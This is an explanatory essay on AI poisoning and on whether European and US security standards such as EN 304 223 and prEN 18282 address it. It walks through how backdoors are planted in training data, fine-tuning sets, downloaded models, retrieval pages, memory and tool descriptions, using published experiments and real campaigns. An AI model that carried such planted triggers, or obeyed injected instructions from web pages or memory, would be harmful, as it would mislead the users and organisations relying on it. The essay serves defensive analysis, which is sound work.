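# Can technical security standards keep up with AI poisoning attacks, and will industry adopt them?

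## What is AI poisoning, and what is a technical standard against it?

AI poisoning is the deliberate corruption of what an AI system learns from or relies on. An attacker may need to control only a little of the material that goes into the system, such as some of the web pages in its training data, the ready-made model its builders downloaded, or a document it looks up while answering a question. This doesn't require breaking into the computer that runs the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

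A technical standard is a published, agreed document that sets requirements or methods an organisation can claim to meet. Several bodies have written or are writing standards that cover poisoning, and these differ widely in their requirements and in whether anyone has to comply.

### How an attacker gets in

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A language model usually acquires its parameters in two steps. In pre-training, developers collect text and code from across the internet, and a training program runs through it, repeatedly making small adjustments to the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The model's behaviour results from these adjustments rather than from rules that someone has written. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller,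 more carefully chosen set of data, such as example answers or ratings that people have provided.

The next stage is deployment, when a company builds the model into a product. The parameters usually stay fixed after that, but the product often adds material to each question, such as company files, search results, or notes from earlier sessions. When the product fetches documents for this purpose, engineers call it retrieval-augmented generation.

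NIST points out that different organisations often carry out these steps. One laboratory pre-trains a model, a second company fine-tunes it, and a third connects it to its own files. At each handover, the recipient trusts a model that someone else trained.

Suppose a software company wants an assistant that completes its programmers' code, and an attacker wants that assistant to suggest code that stores users' passwords in an easily cracked form. The attacker has three ways to do this.

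Data poisoning means tampering with the data used to train or fine-tune a model. For example, an attacker might upload dozens of harmless-looking public code projects that all store passwords badly, then wait for a developer's software to collect them. NIST also describes an attack on training datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, as they often are, instead of the content itself. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Fine-tuning data is vulnerable too, since developers may gather examples and ratings from many people, any of whom could be hostile.

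Model poisoning means tampering with a trained model, or with a pre-trained component that others build on. In this kind of attack, the attacker trains a model to have the bad behavior and uploads it to a public site as a free starting point, and the software company downloads it. This can work even if the company's own training data is clean. NIST also uses the term for attacks on federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model by sending in updates, and a compromised participant can send a malicious one.

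In retrieval poisoning, the attacker edits a page that the assistant consults while running, perhaps in the company's internal wiki or the public manual of a popular code library, so that the page recommends the weak method. The model itself is unchanged, but the assistant fetches the page and passes the advice on. The planted text can be a false statement, as here, or an instruction to the model, which security researchers also call indirect prompt injection.

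In the crudest form of the attack, the assistant writes bad password code for everyone, and someone soon notices. According to NIST, poisoning that damages a model's performance overall tends to show up in ordinary performance figures. A backdoor avoids this because it is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. To install one, the attacker plants bad password code only in files that open with a certain comment, such as one client's name, and leaves sound code everywhere else. The model learns this association in training, and then writes bad code for that client but good code in every test the company thinks to run. Researchers first showed the effect in 2017 with images. They added a small patch to some training pictures and changed the labels, and the resulting classifier put any picture with the patch into the class they had chosen.

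The attacker may not need to control the labels, the correct answers that accompany training examples. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls only the examples, and someone else labels them. NIST considers this a realistic assumption in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing service and antivirus tools supply the label.

Some systems, such as spam filters, also keep learning after release, so attackers can try to poison them as many times as they like. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails that tried to retrain Gmail's filter so that later malicious messages would get through.

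Definitions of "poisoning" differ. NIST generally reserves the word for attacks at the training stage, but it classifies "knowledge base poisoning" as indirect prompt injection. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), counts the corruption of data used in retrieval as data poisoning. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers cybersecurity, is worded more narrowly. It names attacks on the training data set and on pre-trained components used in training, but not poisoned documents, although its general requirement of resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs probably covers them. A company could therefore truthfully claim to have dealt with "data poisoning" under one definition while leaving its assistant's document store open to anyone with editing rights.

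### Why poisoning is not an ordinary bug

If the same weakness had entered a product in the usual way, because a programmer called the wrong function, someone would report it. An engineer would then find the line, change it, rerun the tests and ship an update, and anyone with access to the code could confirm that the line was gone.

The poisoned assistant's fault lies in its learned parameters, or weights, not in the code that runs the model, which works as intended. A large model has billions of weights, and no single one means anything to a person reading it. NIST warns that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights for planted weaknesses in the way they can often audit open-source software. Deleting the attacker's files from the training set after training does not help either, because the files have already influenced the weights.

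Repair therefore means changing the model. NIST's listed options are pruning (cutting out parts of the network), fine-tuning and retraining. The developer must first find out that a backdoor exists, which is the hard part. Lighter repairs can fail. Researchers have built backdoors that survive retraining the network's last few layers on clean data, and others that survive safety training. Starting again from data the developer trusts is the most thorough remedy, but it can cost as much as building the original model and requires knowing which data to trust.

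Retrieval poisoning is easier to undo. Removing the poisoned document fixes the problem, provided that someone finds it and the system has not already copied the document's advice into its memory or a customer's code.

Modern cryptography often uses algorithms that mathematicians can prove secure under stated conditions, so people drafting an encryption standard can name an algorithm and have good reason to expect it to hold up for years. NIST notes that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may show that they don't. Certified defences are training methods with a mathematical guarantee that a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given prediction, but NIST believes they need more research before they suit complex models and varied data.

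### The kinds of document that people call standards

In security, people use the word "standard" for anything from a glossary to a text with consequences in court.

The lightest kind of standard is a taxonomy, a classification with agreed terms, such as the NIST document. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and it describes defences and their limits. NIST is a US government agency, but the document states that it is voluntary. Its main use is to give later standards a shared vocabulary. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on November 9, 2026, with comments open until December 18. The draft concentrates on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, which is an odd choice for a document meant to establish a common language.

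OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, serves a similar purpose by publishing ranked lists of the most serious risks in a given kind of software, including applications built on language models. Many developers read these lists, though no government backs them.

One text has gone through most of the steps from advice to formal standard. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency first published guidelines, which are advice on good practice, for developing AI systems securely. The British government then issued a code of practice, which sets out how a government or an industry expects organisations to behave but does not compel them. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* identifies these two documents as the foundation for the ETSI work that followed.

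Next, in April 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a technical specification, which sets requirements and can be approved by an ETSI technical committee alone. In December 2025, ETSI issued a version under the same title as a full European Standard, EN 304 223. That status requires broader agreement, and national standards organisations voted to approve it, IoT Insider reported. *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025) also lists an ETSI technical report, a non-binding explanatory document, that guides organisations through putting the April specification into practice.

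Two other European bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, run a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of more than thirty countries. Their international counterparts, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), issue joint standards labelled ISO/IEC. The European and international bodies borrow from each other's work. For example, CEN-CENELEC took the draft's definition of data poisoning, with small changes, from an ISO/IEC text on AI security that was itself still a draft.

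### Voluntary, contractual and legal force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a specification from a recognised body "with which compliance is not compulsory". But a standard can gain force through a contract. A bank, for example, can refuse to buy a code assistant unless the seller promises in the contract to meet a named standard, and a seller that then fails to meet it is in breach. This contractual force works equally well for a formal standard or an OWASP list. A standard gains legal force when a law or regulator demands compliance or attaches some benefit to it.

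In the EU, following a harmonised standard brings a legal benefit. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of a particular law. CEN, CENELEC or ETSI drafts it, and the Commission checks the result. If the standard properly covers the legal requirements, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and the standard then carries a presumption of conformity. Article 40 of the EU AI Act applies this presumption to high-risk systems (those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit) and to general-purpose models. Authorities must presume that a system or model that meets the harmonised standard also meets the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers.

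The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption puts the burden on public authorities to disprove conformity. A company can ignore the standard and comply with the law another way, but it must then show that its defences against poisoning are adequate. Codes of practice under the Act, including the one for general-purpose models, do not carry this presumption.

Not every European Standard is a harmonised one. Estonia's standards body, EVS, adopted EN 304 223 as a national standard at the end of 2025, and its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. The standard intended to support the legal requirements for AI security in Article 15 is a separate CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18282, which JTC 21 prepared at the Commission's request. It went out for comment in May 2026 with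 a warning on the cover that it was not yet a European Standard.

Someone also has to check that a product meets the standard its maker cites. This check is called conformity assessment, which the EU AI Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. Depending on the product and the rules, either the maker or an independent body does it. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* entry for a European report on the subject includes testing, inspection and certification among the possible activities. Conformity is narrower than safety. If a standard requires a record of where training data came from, an assessor can confirm that the record is complete, but the model may still have a backdoor.

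A standard is useful against poisoning if it meets two conditions. It must address the attacks that people can mount now, not only those its authors knew about when they began drafting, and the organisations that matter must follow it. For the code assistant, those organisations include the company that sells it, the laboratory that pre-trained the model, the site that hosted the download and whoever compiled the training data. The others matter because a seller that complies with every clause can still ship a backdoor that somebody else put there.

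## How have poisoning attacks changed?

Until late 2025, researchers studying the poisoning of pre-training data usually assumed that an attacker had to control some fixed percentage of it. One 2024 experiment used 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, and 0.1% of a very large training set is more than most attackers could plant. If the assumption were right, poisoning would become harder as models grew.

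### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Half of the models got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all in the two smallest sizes, got half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained three models for each combination of settings.

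The backdoor was crude and was meant to make the model produce nonsense after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas many other backdoors only show up after fine-tuning. They measured perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is to a model, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

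With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size passed 200 by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. Although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, this gave it no extra protection. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

Two further sets of experiments showed the same pattern. In the first, the researchers took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the second, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000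 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results. The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests that came without the trigger or with a similar phrase in its place.

The small amount of poisoned data needed makes it hard to write a limit into a standard. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the 600-million-parameter model would normally train on, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest model. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the larger set, they would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

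Suppose a standard allowed no more than 0.001% of training tokens to come from sources that nobody had vetted.

| Size of training set | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents that fit under a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 1,550 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.0000042% | about 59,500 |

The limit would stop this attack on the smallest set, where even 100 documents were too few for it to work. On the 260-billion-token set, the limit would allow six times as many documents as the attacker needs. The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest model the researchers trained had 13 billion parameters. If the pattern holds at that scale, the limit would have to drop to about one token in 24 million, and a developer would have to vet practically every document to enforce it.

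Planting 250 documents doesn't look hard. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set.

Writing "250" into a standard would be a mistake, because the number comes from one simple backdoor that produces gibberish, which few attackers would find useful. A more complex behaviour, such as an agent that misbehaves only in certain circumstances, may take more examples. The researchers also didn't test whether their pre-training backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They therefore say that they have not demonstrated an attack from start to finish. They also note that defenders have an advantage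 because they can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it.

### When the share of poison does matter

A percentage still means something for a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, left backdoors aside and studied how poison lowers a model's general quality. They trained pairs of models that were identical except that one had poison in its data, and compared their perplexity on the same clean text:

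Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

In these runs, Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C is a constant. The exponent *a* matters most for a standard because it determines how much reducing the poisoned share lowers Δ.

The measured exponents were not whole numbers, whereas the simplest theory predicts *a* = 2. In that theory, training brings a model close to a minimum of its error, where the error curve is flat, so a small change in the parameters raises the error only in proportion to the square of the change. A small amount of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, so the damage grows as ε², and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that no smooth theory of this kind can generally produce exponents that are not whole numbers.

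The proposed explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in the data. Clipping them discards some of that information, but keeping them lets in more of the poison. The best compromise changes with the amount of poison, so the relationship is no longer smooth.

They worked this out exactly for a simplified regression problem in which the chance of an example exceeding size *t* is t^(−q). When the data are scarce relative to the number of features to learn, *a* = q/(q + 2), because each feature appears in only a few clean examples and a single poisoned one can overwhelm them. When the data are ample, *a* = 2 − 2/q, because each feature has many clean examples to dilute the poison. If q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poison a hundredfold would reduce the damage tenfold with scarce data and a hundredfold with ample data, whereas the smooth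 theory predicts a ten-thousandfold reduction.

Halder and colleagues extend this result to language models using assumptions they call modelling hypotheses. Under these assumptions, the exponent starts near 1 early in training. It then falls towards 0 in smaller models, at which point the share hardly matters, but rises in larger models, so reducing the share helps more. Halder and colleagues used more poison than backdoor researchers do, and they warn that the law may not hold for very small shares. The 0.00016% share in the Souly experiments may well fall outside the law's range, and the two results don't conflict. Limiting the share of low-quality text could protect a model's general performance without preventing a backdoor.

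### Ten examples among a thousand

Companies that fine-tune a downloaded model often take their examples from a public repository or an outside supplier. The benchmark *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, May 2026) measured how exposed this leaves them to poisoning by fine-tuning 12 open models, with between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones.

This attack aims to make a model include a chosen item in its answers whenever it does one kind of task, and behave normally otherwise. It needs no trigger phrase. In the main test, the task was writing a poem from a title, and the item was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. An item such as "Guatemala" is harmless in a poem, but a real attacker could choose a brand or a political claim.

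On average, the attack succeeded in 38.8% of the poems. Success varied a lot with the design of the poisoned examples. With the most effective design for each model, the success rate exceeded 70% in 11 of the 12 models, with a high of 91.5%. Model size made no consistent difference. The item appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point on average, so a company running the usual tests would have seen nothing wrong.

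On the other two tasks, both story writing, average success was only 22.0% and 12.3%. Longer outputs were harder to poison. Mentioning the item five times in each poisoned example, instead of once, roughly doubled the success rate. The models could also generalise beyond the examples they were given. When the attack called for any year within a certain range, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models went on to use 39 different years on average. A search of the outputs for the exact years planted in the data would have missed most of these.

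The training method made one of the biggest differences. The main results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Mean success in this comparison was 43.1% with LoRA, but only 4.7% when the researchers updated all the model's weights. Two companies could therefore use the same contaminated file and face a ninefold difference in risk, while a rule about the percentage of suspect data would apply equally to both. Sun and colleagues tested only open-ended English writing, did not evaluate defences systematically, and ran only a preliminary test with more than 1% poison.

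Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) ran a smaller experiment with more serious potential consequences. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, they fine-tuned two models to classify security alerts as harmful or harmless. They added malicious alerts from a user named Alice to the training data and labelled them all harmless. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test. The models classified 82.7% of ordinary alerts correctly, compared with about 18% before fine-tuning, so a busy security team might well have mistaken the poisoned version for an improvement.

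Poisoning accounts for only part of the 100% figure for one of the two models, because that model already dismissed 71% of Alice's alerts after fine-tuning on clean data. The other model dismissed 20% after clean fine-tuning. All the alerts were artificial and followed one simple pattern.

### From training data to pages, memory and tools

An attacker who poisons a training set has to wait for a developer to collect the data, train a model and release it, and may never learn whether the attack worked. Now that developers have given chatbots access to the web, company files and stored notes, attackers can also influence a chatbot without tampering with its training data. A planted web page, for example, can affect an answer as soon as the chatbot's search tool finds it.

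Attackers may be able to poison AI answers just by posting comments on ordinary websites. Antipov (2026) reported in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* that researchers at Cornell University found AI search tools can give more weight to text from ordinary users than to vetted sources. Anyone can post a comment, so an attacker doesn't need to break into a respected site.

Memory makes the effects of an attack last longer. Many assistants now save facts and preferences between conversations, so an attacker who plants a false preference can influence later answers on unrelated subjects. Microsoft (2026) describes a version that needs one click. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the site as a trusted source. When the user asks for a recommendation weeks later, they have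 no reason to connect the answer with the button.

Poisoning attacks don't always require the user to click on anything. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) describes a threat model published by the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent reads hidden text on a web page, saves it as a fact and relies on it in a different task weeks later.

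Attackers can also use tool descriptions. An agent decides which tool to use, and how, partly by reading a short description that the tool's maker has written. Whoever controls that description can add an instruction for the model to read, and may be able to do so after a company has reviewed and approved the tool. The attack can work even if the company's training data, model and documents are all clean.

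Attackers can also use more kinds of data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on models that handle images as well as text. Some researchers have poisoned the component that turns images into numbers, without altering the language model. Others have studied harmful signals split between an image and text, each of which looks harmless on its own. A company that screens text and images separately could miss these signals.

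### What has happened outside the laboratory

The most closely studied real campaign is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded in March 2025 that the network's real audience was chatbots. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying the sites were "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. Researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming". NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

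Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less disinformation. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. They found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites these figures as giving little support to the grooming theory. Alyukov and colleagues think that chatbots refer to such sites mostly in a "data void", where reliable sources have published little on the question.

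The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard asked about false claims that the network itself had spread, as Lawfare notes, and the network faces the least competition on those questions. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was small. I read it only as a reason to doubt that flooding the web changes answers to ordinary questions, not as proof that grooming fails. Data voids may still be worth targeting, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting them.

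A more recent campaign was quicker and more obviously built for machines. In August 2026 a website calling itself the Hanover Institute published 124 reports, more than 560,000 words, in nine days. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) identified it as an attempt to make chatbots argue Israel's case. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) notes that none of the reports had a byline and many of their titles were questions. An advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* (2026).

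That is more text than the 250 poisoned documents in the Souly experiments contained, which suggests that volume is no longer much of an obstacle. But the comparison is limited, because political argument on a website doesn't install a hidden trigger, and nobody has shown that the reports entered a training set.

The site used technology designed to get its material cited by ChatGPT and similar tools, according to Wullman's *124 reports in nine days* (2026). But officials conceded that millions had gone into the wider effort with unimpressive results so far, Wullman reported in a Hebrew article, *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* (2026). An earlier part of the Israeli effort involved nine websites, and the strategists behind them checked their work on an imitation AI platform they had built themselves, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). Results from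 that platform are weak evidence about the chatbots people actually use.

Some people poison AI systems for sport or protest. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit forum devoted to data poisoning gained 46,000 followers within about eight months, and such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This incident shows that the method can work, but gives little indication of how often it does.

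Ordinary businesses have also joined in. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant favourable instructions in assistants' memories. The companies worked in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons helps to explain the spread. However, Microsoft counted attempts and gives no figure for how many users received a biased recommendation. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

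Fraud provides the clearest link between poisoning and a victim. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described criminals who planted false airline support numbers on hacked government and university websites, among other places, so that AI assistants would present them as official. Perplexity, an AI search tool, gave a false number for Emirates. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes a man who found fraudulent charges on his credit card the next morning, though this is a commentator's account of a single case. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes similar numbers in searches for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support, aimed partly at people trying to report an earlier fraud. None of these sources gives a total for the money lost.

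On model-sharing sites, security companies have found model files that run hostile code as soon as someone loads them. This is conventional malware in an AI file format, and a scanner can look for the code. Karlsen and Eilertsen warn about a different attack, though their example is still an experiment. This attack is harder to detect because the file would contain only a model that works well apart from one blind spot.

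So the known damage is modest, and most of it comes from planted web pages rather than poisoned training data. None of the cases above involves a backdoor in a commercial model's weights. Sceptics can fairly say that researchers have demonstrated far more in the laboratory than attackers are known to have done. But known cases are a poor measure of actual attacks, because a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and a person who buys the wrong software on an assistant's advice has little reason to report an attack.

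## What do current standards require against poisoning?

The main finished standard with requirements on AI poisoning is EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as their own and withdraw anything that conflicted. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 covers poisoning at greater length, but it is still a draft. Most other documents a company is likely to come across, including a new international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, are advisory.

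A hypothetical recruitment firm can illustrate what these documents require. The firm downloads a free open model, scrapes several thousand public career profiles, and fine-tunes the model on them to rank job applicants. When an applicant lists an unfamiliar qualification, the firm's product looks it up online. Someone who sells worthless certificates and wants their holders to rank higher could plant fake profiles on sites the firm scrapes (data poisoning), publish a tampered model for the firm to download (model poisoning), or edit a page that the product looks up (retrieval poisoning).

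### Mandatory and recommended

EN 304 223 contains 72 provisions under 13 principles, which ETSI groups into five phases of a system's life. Secure design covers staff training, design choices, threat analysis and human responsibility. Secure development covers assets, infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation and testing. This phase contains most of the provisions relevant to poisoning. Deployment has one principle, on communicating with users. Maintenance has two, on updates and monitoring, and end of life has one, on disposing of data and models.

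The standard gives most duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the data and its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles, and the recruitment firm holds all three.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a firm can claim to meet the standard without following any of the recommendations.

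| Subject | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Include data poisoning in the analysis and review it regularly |
| Assets | Keep an inventory; track, authenticate and secure assets, with version control | Be able to restore a known good state |
| Outside components and suppliers | Assess AI-specific risks; justify in writing the use of a poorly documented model; re-run evaluations on released models | Make sure that suppliers follow the standard |
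| Data checks | Check and sanitise data, and repeat this when user feedback or continuous learning leads to a revised model | |
| Public training data | Record how the developer obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it | Record the web address, date and time for each source |
| Testing | Test every released model as part of a security assessment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
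| Monitoring | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for signs of poisoning; track performance over time |

The monitoring provisions are the oddest, because they require operators to keep logs but only recommend reading them to check whether the model has started to behave strangely.

Five of the standard's 72 provisions mention poisoning by name, three of them in recommendations and two in requirements. One of the requirements is about documenting public training data. The other calls for controls against attacks through an API, the interface that lets customers' software use a model, and gives rate limits as an example of how to slow down an attacker trying to poison the model. The standard doesn't define model poisoning or mention backdoors.

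One mandatory provision goes much further. Developers and system operators must ensure that their systems are designed and built to withstand adversarial attacks, which by ETSI's definition include data poisoning. On paper, the recruitment firm's system therefore has to withstand poisoning. But the provision doesn't specify how strong an attack the system must withstand, how to test it, or what counts as a pass. Another provision lets operators weigh the cost of controls against their own corporate risk tolerance, and a third states that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls in place. An assessor would probably struggle to fail a firm based on the word "withstand" alone.

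### The downloaded model

Before using the open model, the firm must assess its AI-specific security risks. If the model is poorly documented, the firm must be able to justify the choice in writing, for instance because no other supplier existed. It must also add mitigating controls and share the justification with the product's users. The firm must re-run evaluations itself instead of relying on the publisher's results.

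These steps would probably steer the firm away from an anonymous upload with no description, but they would do less against an attacker who writes good documentation and installs a backdoor that ordinary evaluations miss.

The standard also requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components that they share. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. The firm can calculate the hash of its download and compare it with the developer's. A mismatch would reveal that someone had swapped or altered the file on the way. However, the hashes will still match if the developer poisoned the model before calculating the original hash.

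The publisher may not follow the standard. ETSI notes that some developer provisions are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models, and the standard is not designed for academics whose systems are only for research. A university group could release a research model without applying the standard, and the recruitment firm could then build a product on it. The duties would fall on the firm, which knows less than the group about how the model was trained.

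Hashes are also useful inside the firm. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends recording checksums or fingerprints of the approved weights after training, then comparing them before deployment and at each update. This would reveal any change an intruder made to the weights between the firm's last test and release. The guidance also calls for a chain of custody and for reproducible pipelines, which let a team repeat a training run and check whether it gets the same result.

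### The scraped profiles

The career profiles come from sites where anyone can post, so the firm's main mandatory duty is to keep records. ETSI explains that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so developers need to be able to trace a reported attack back to their own files.

Suppose that six months after launch, a security researcher reports that someone bought an expired career site on 3 March and filled it with fake profiles. The firm can find the affected profiles quickly and decide whether to retrain if it recorded the address and collection date of every page. A record saying only that it scraped "four public career sites in spring" would not let it tell which profiles are fake. However, recording addresses and dates is recommended, not required. A lenient assessor might accept the vaguer record because it does describe where the data came from.

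The firm must also apply "checks and sanitisation" to its data. ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content, but leaves the method open. Ten fake profiles among a thousand, the dose that often sufficed in the PoisonForge experiments, would pass a filter for duplicates, malware and abusive language because they would look like ordinary profiles. A firm that ran only this filter could still say that it had checked its data. The provision also refers readers to clause 5.2.2 for the rules on open source, but that clause covers infrastructure and doesn't mention open source, apparently because of a drafting error.

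*AI Data Security* gives more specific methods. The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published this voluntary guidance in May 2025. The agencies recommend tracking provenance, checking stored and transferred data against hashes, and authenticating changes with digital signatures. They also discuss the attack in which someone buys expired domains that appear in a published dataset. To counter it, the dataset's compiler can publish a hash for each item, and a developer can discard any page that no longer matches. This would protect the recruitment firm if it had started from somebody else's list of addresses, but it wouldn't help with pages that the firm was the first to collect, because there is no earlier version to compare them with.

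OWASP also recommends monitoring training for statistical anomalies in the data and unexpected patterns in the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. It suggests looking for behaviour that appears only with particular inputs. These techniques are more specific than anything in EN 304 223, but naming them doesn't show how well they work against a careful attacker.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report*, which ETSI published in 2024, also covers techniques, with separate clauses on poisoning and backdoor attacks. Each clause separates defences that strengthen the model itself from those that work with any model. EN 304 223 doesn't list the report among its references, so a firm that reads only the standard may not learn of it.

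### When something goes wrong

EN 304 223 partly allows for the difficulty of repairing poisoned weights. Developers must provide security updates "where possible" and have contingency plans for when they can't. Developers and operators must also create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan for the AI system. For the recruitment firm, a sensible recovery plan would include an untouched copy of the downloaded model, the version of the ranking model from before the latest training run, and the data used at each stage. The standard only recommends that operators make sure they can restore a known good state, although a recovery plan would be of little use without one.

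Developers who identify a security threat they can't resolve must also inform system operators, who must inform end-users. If the firm's analysis can't rule out a backdoor in the open model, the firm apparently has to inform the recruiters who use the product. A firm that would rather avoid telling users has some reason not to look too hard for poisoning, especially as including it in the threat analysis is only a recommendation.

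### How the European draft gets from risks to measures

The recruitment firm has a particular stake in prEN 18282 because its product counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the final standard in January 2027.

EN 304 223 mostly lists duties, whereas CEN-CENELEC sets out a step-by-step analysis. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) determines the relevant circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and then threats, works out which risks are relevant, and selects measures. Later clauses cover testing and documentation.

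For the recruitment firm, the chain might start with circumstances such as training on pages that strangers can edit and the money applicants can gain from a high ranking. The vulnerability would be that nobody vets profiles before they enter the training set, and the threat would be a certificate seller who plants profiles. The risk combines the probability of this attack with the severity of the harm, which here falls on qualified people who lose out on jobs. The firm then decides whether the risk is acceptable or calls for measures.

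This approach requires the firm to give a reason for each defence, and an assessor can follow the reasoning. It also relies heavily on the firm's own early judgements. A firm that considers poisoning improbable may adopt few defences against it, and before the Souly experiments, a firm could have reached that conclusion in good faith.

CEN-CENELEC puts the measures against data poisoning and model poisoning in separate clauses and divides each clause under the same five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. These verbs come from Article 15 of the AI Act and were already in the scope of the original proposal for the standard, which BSI, the British standards body, posted for comment as *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*.

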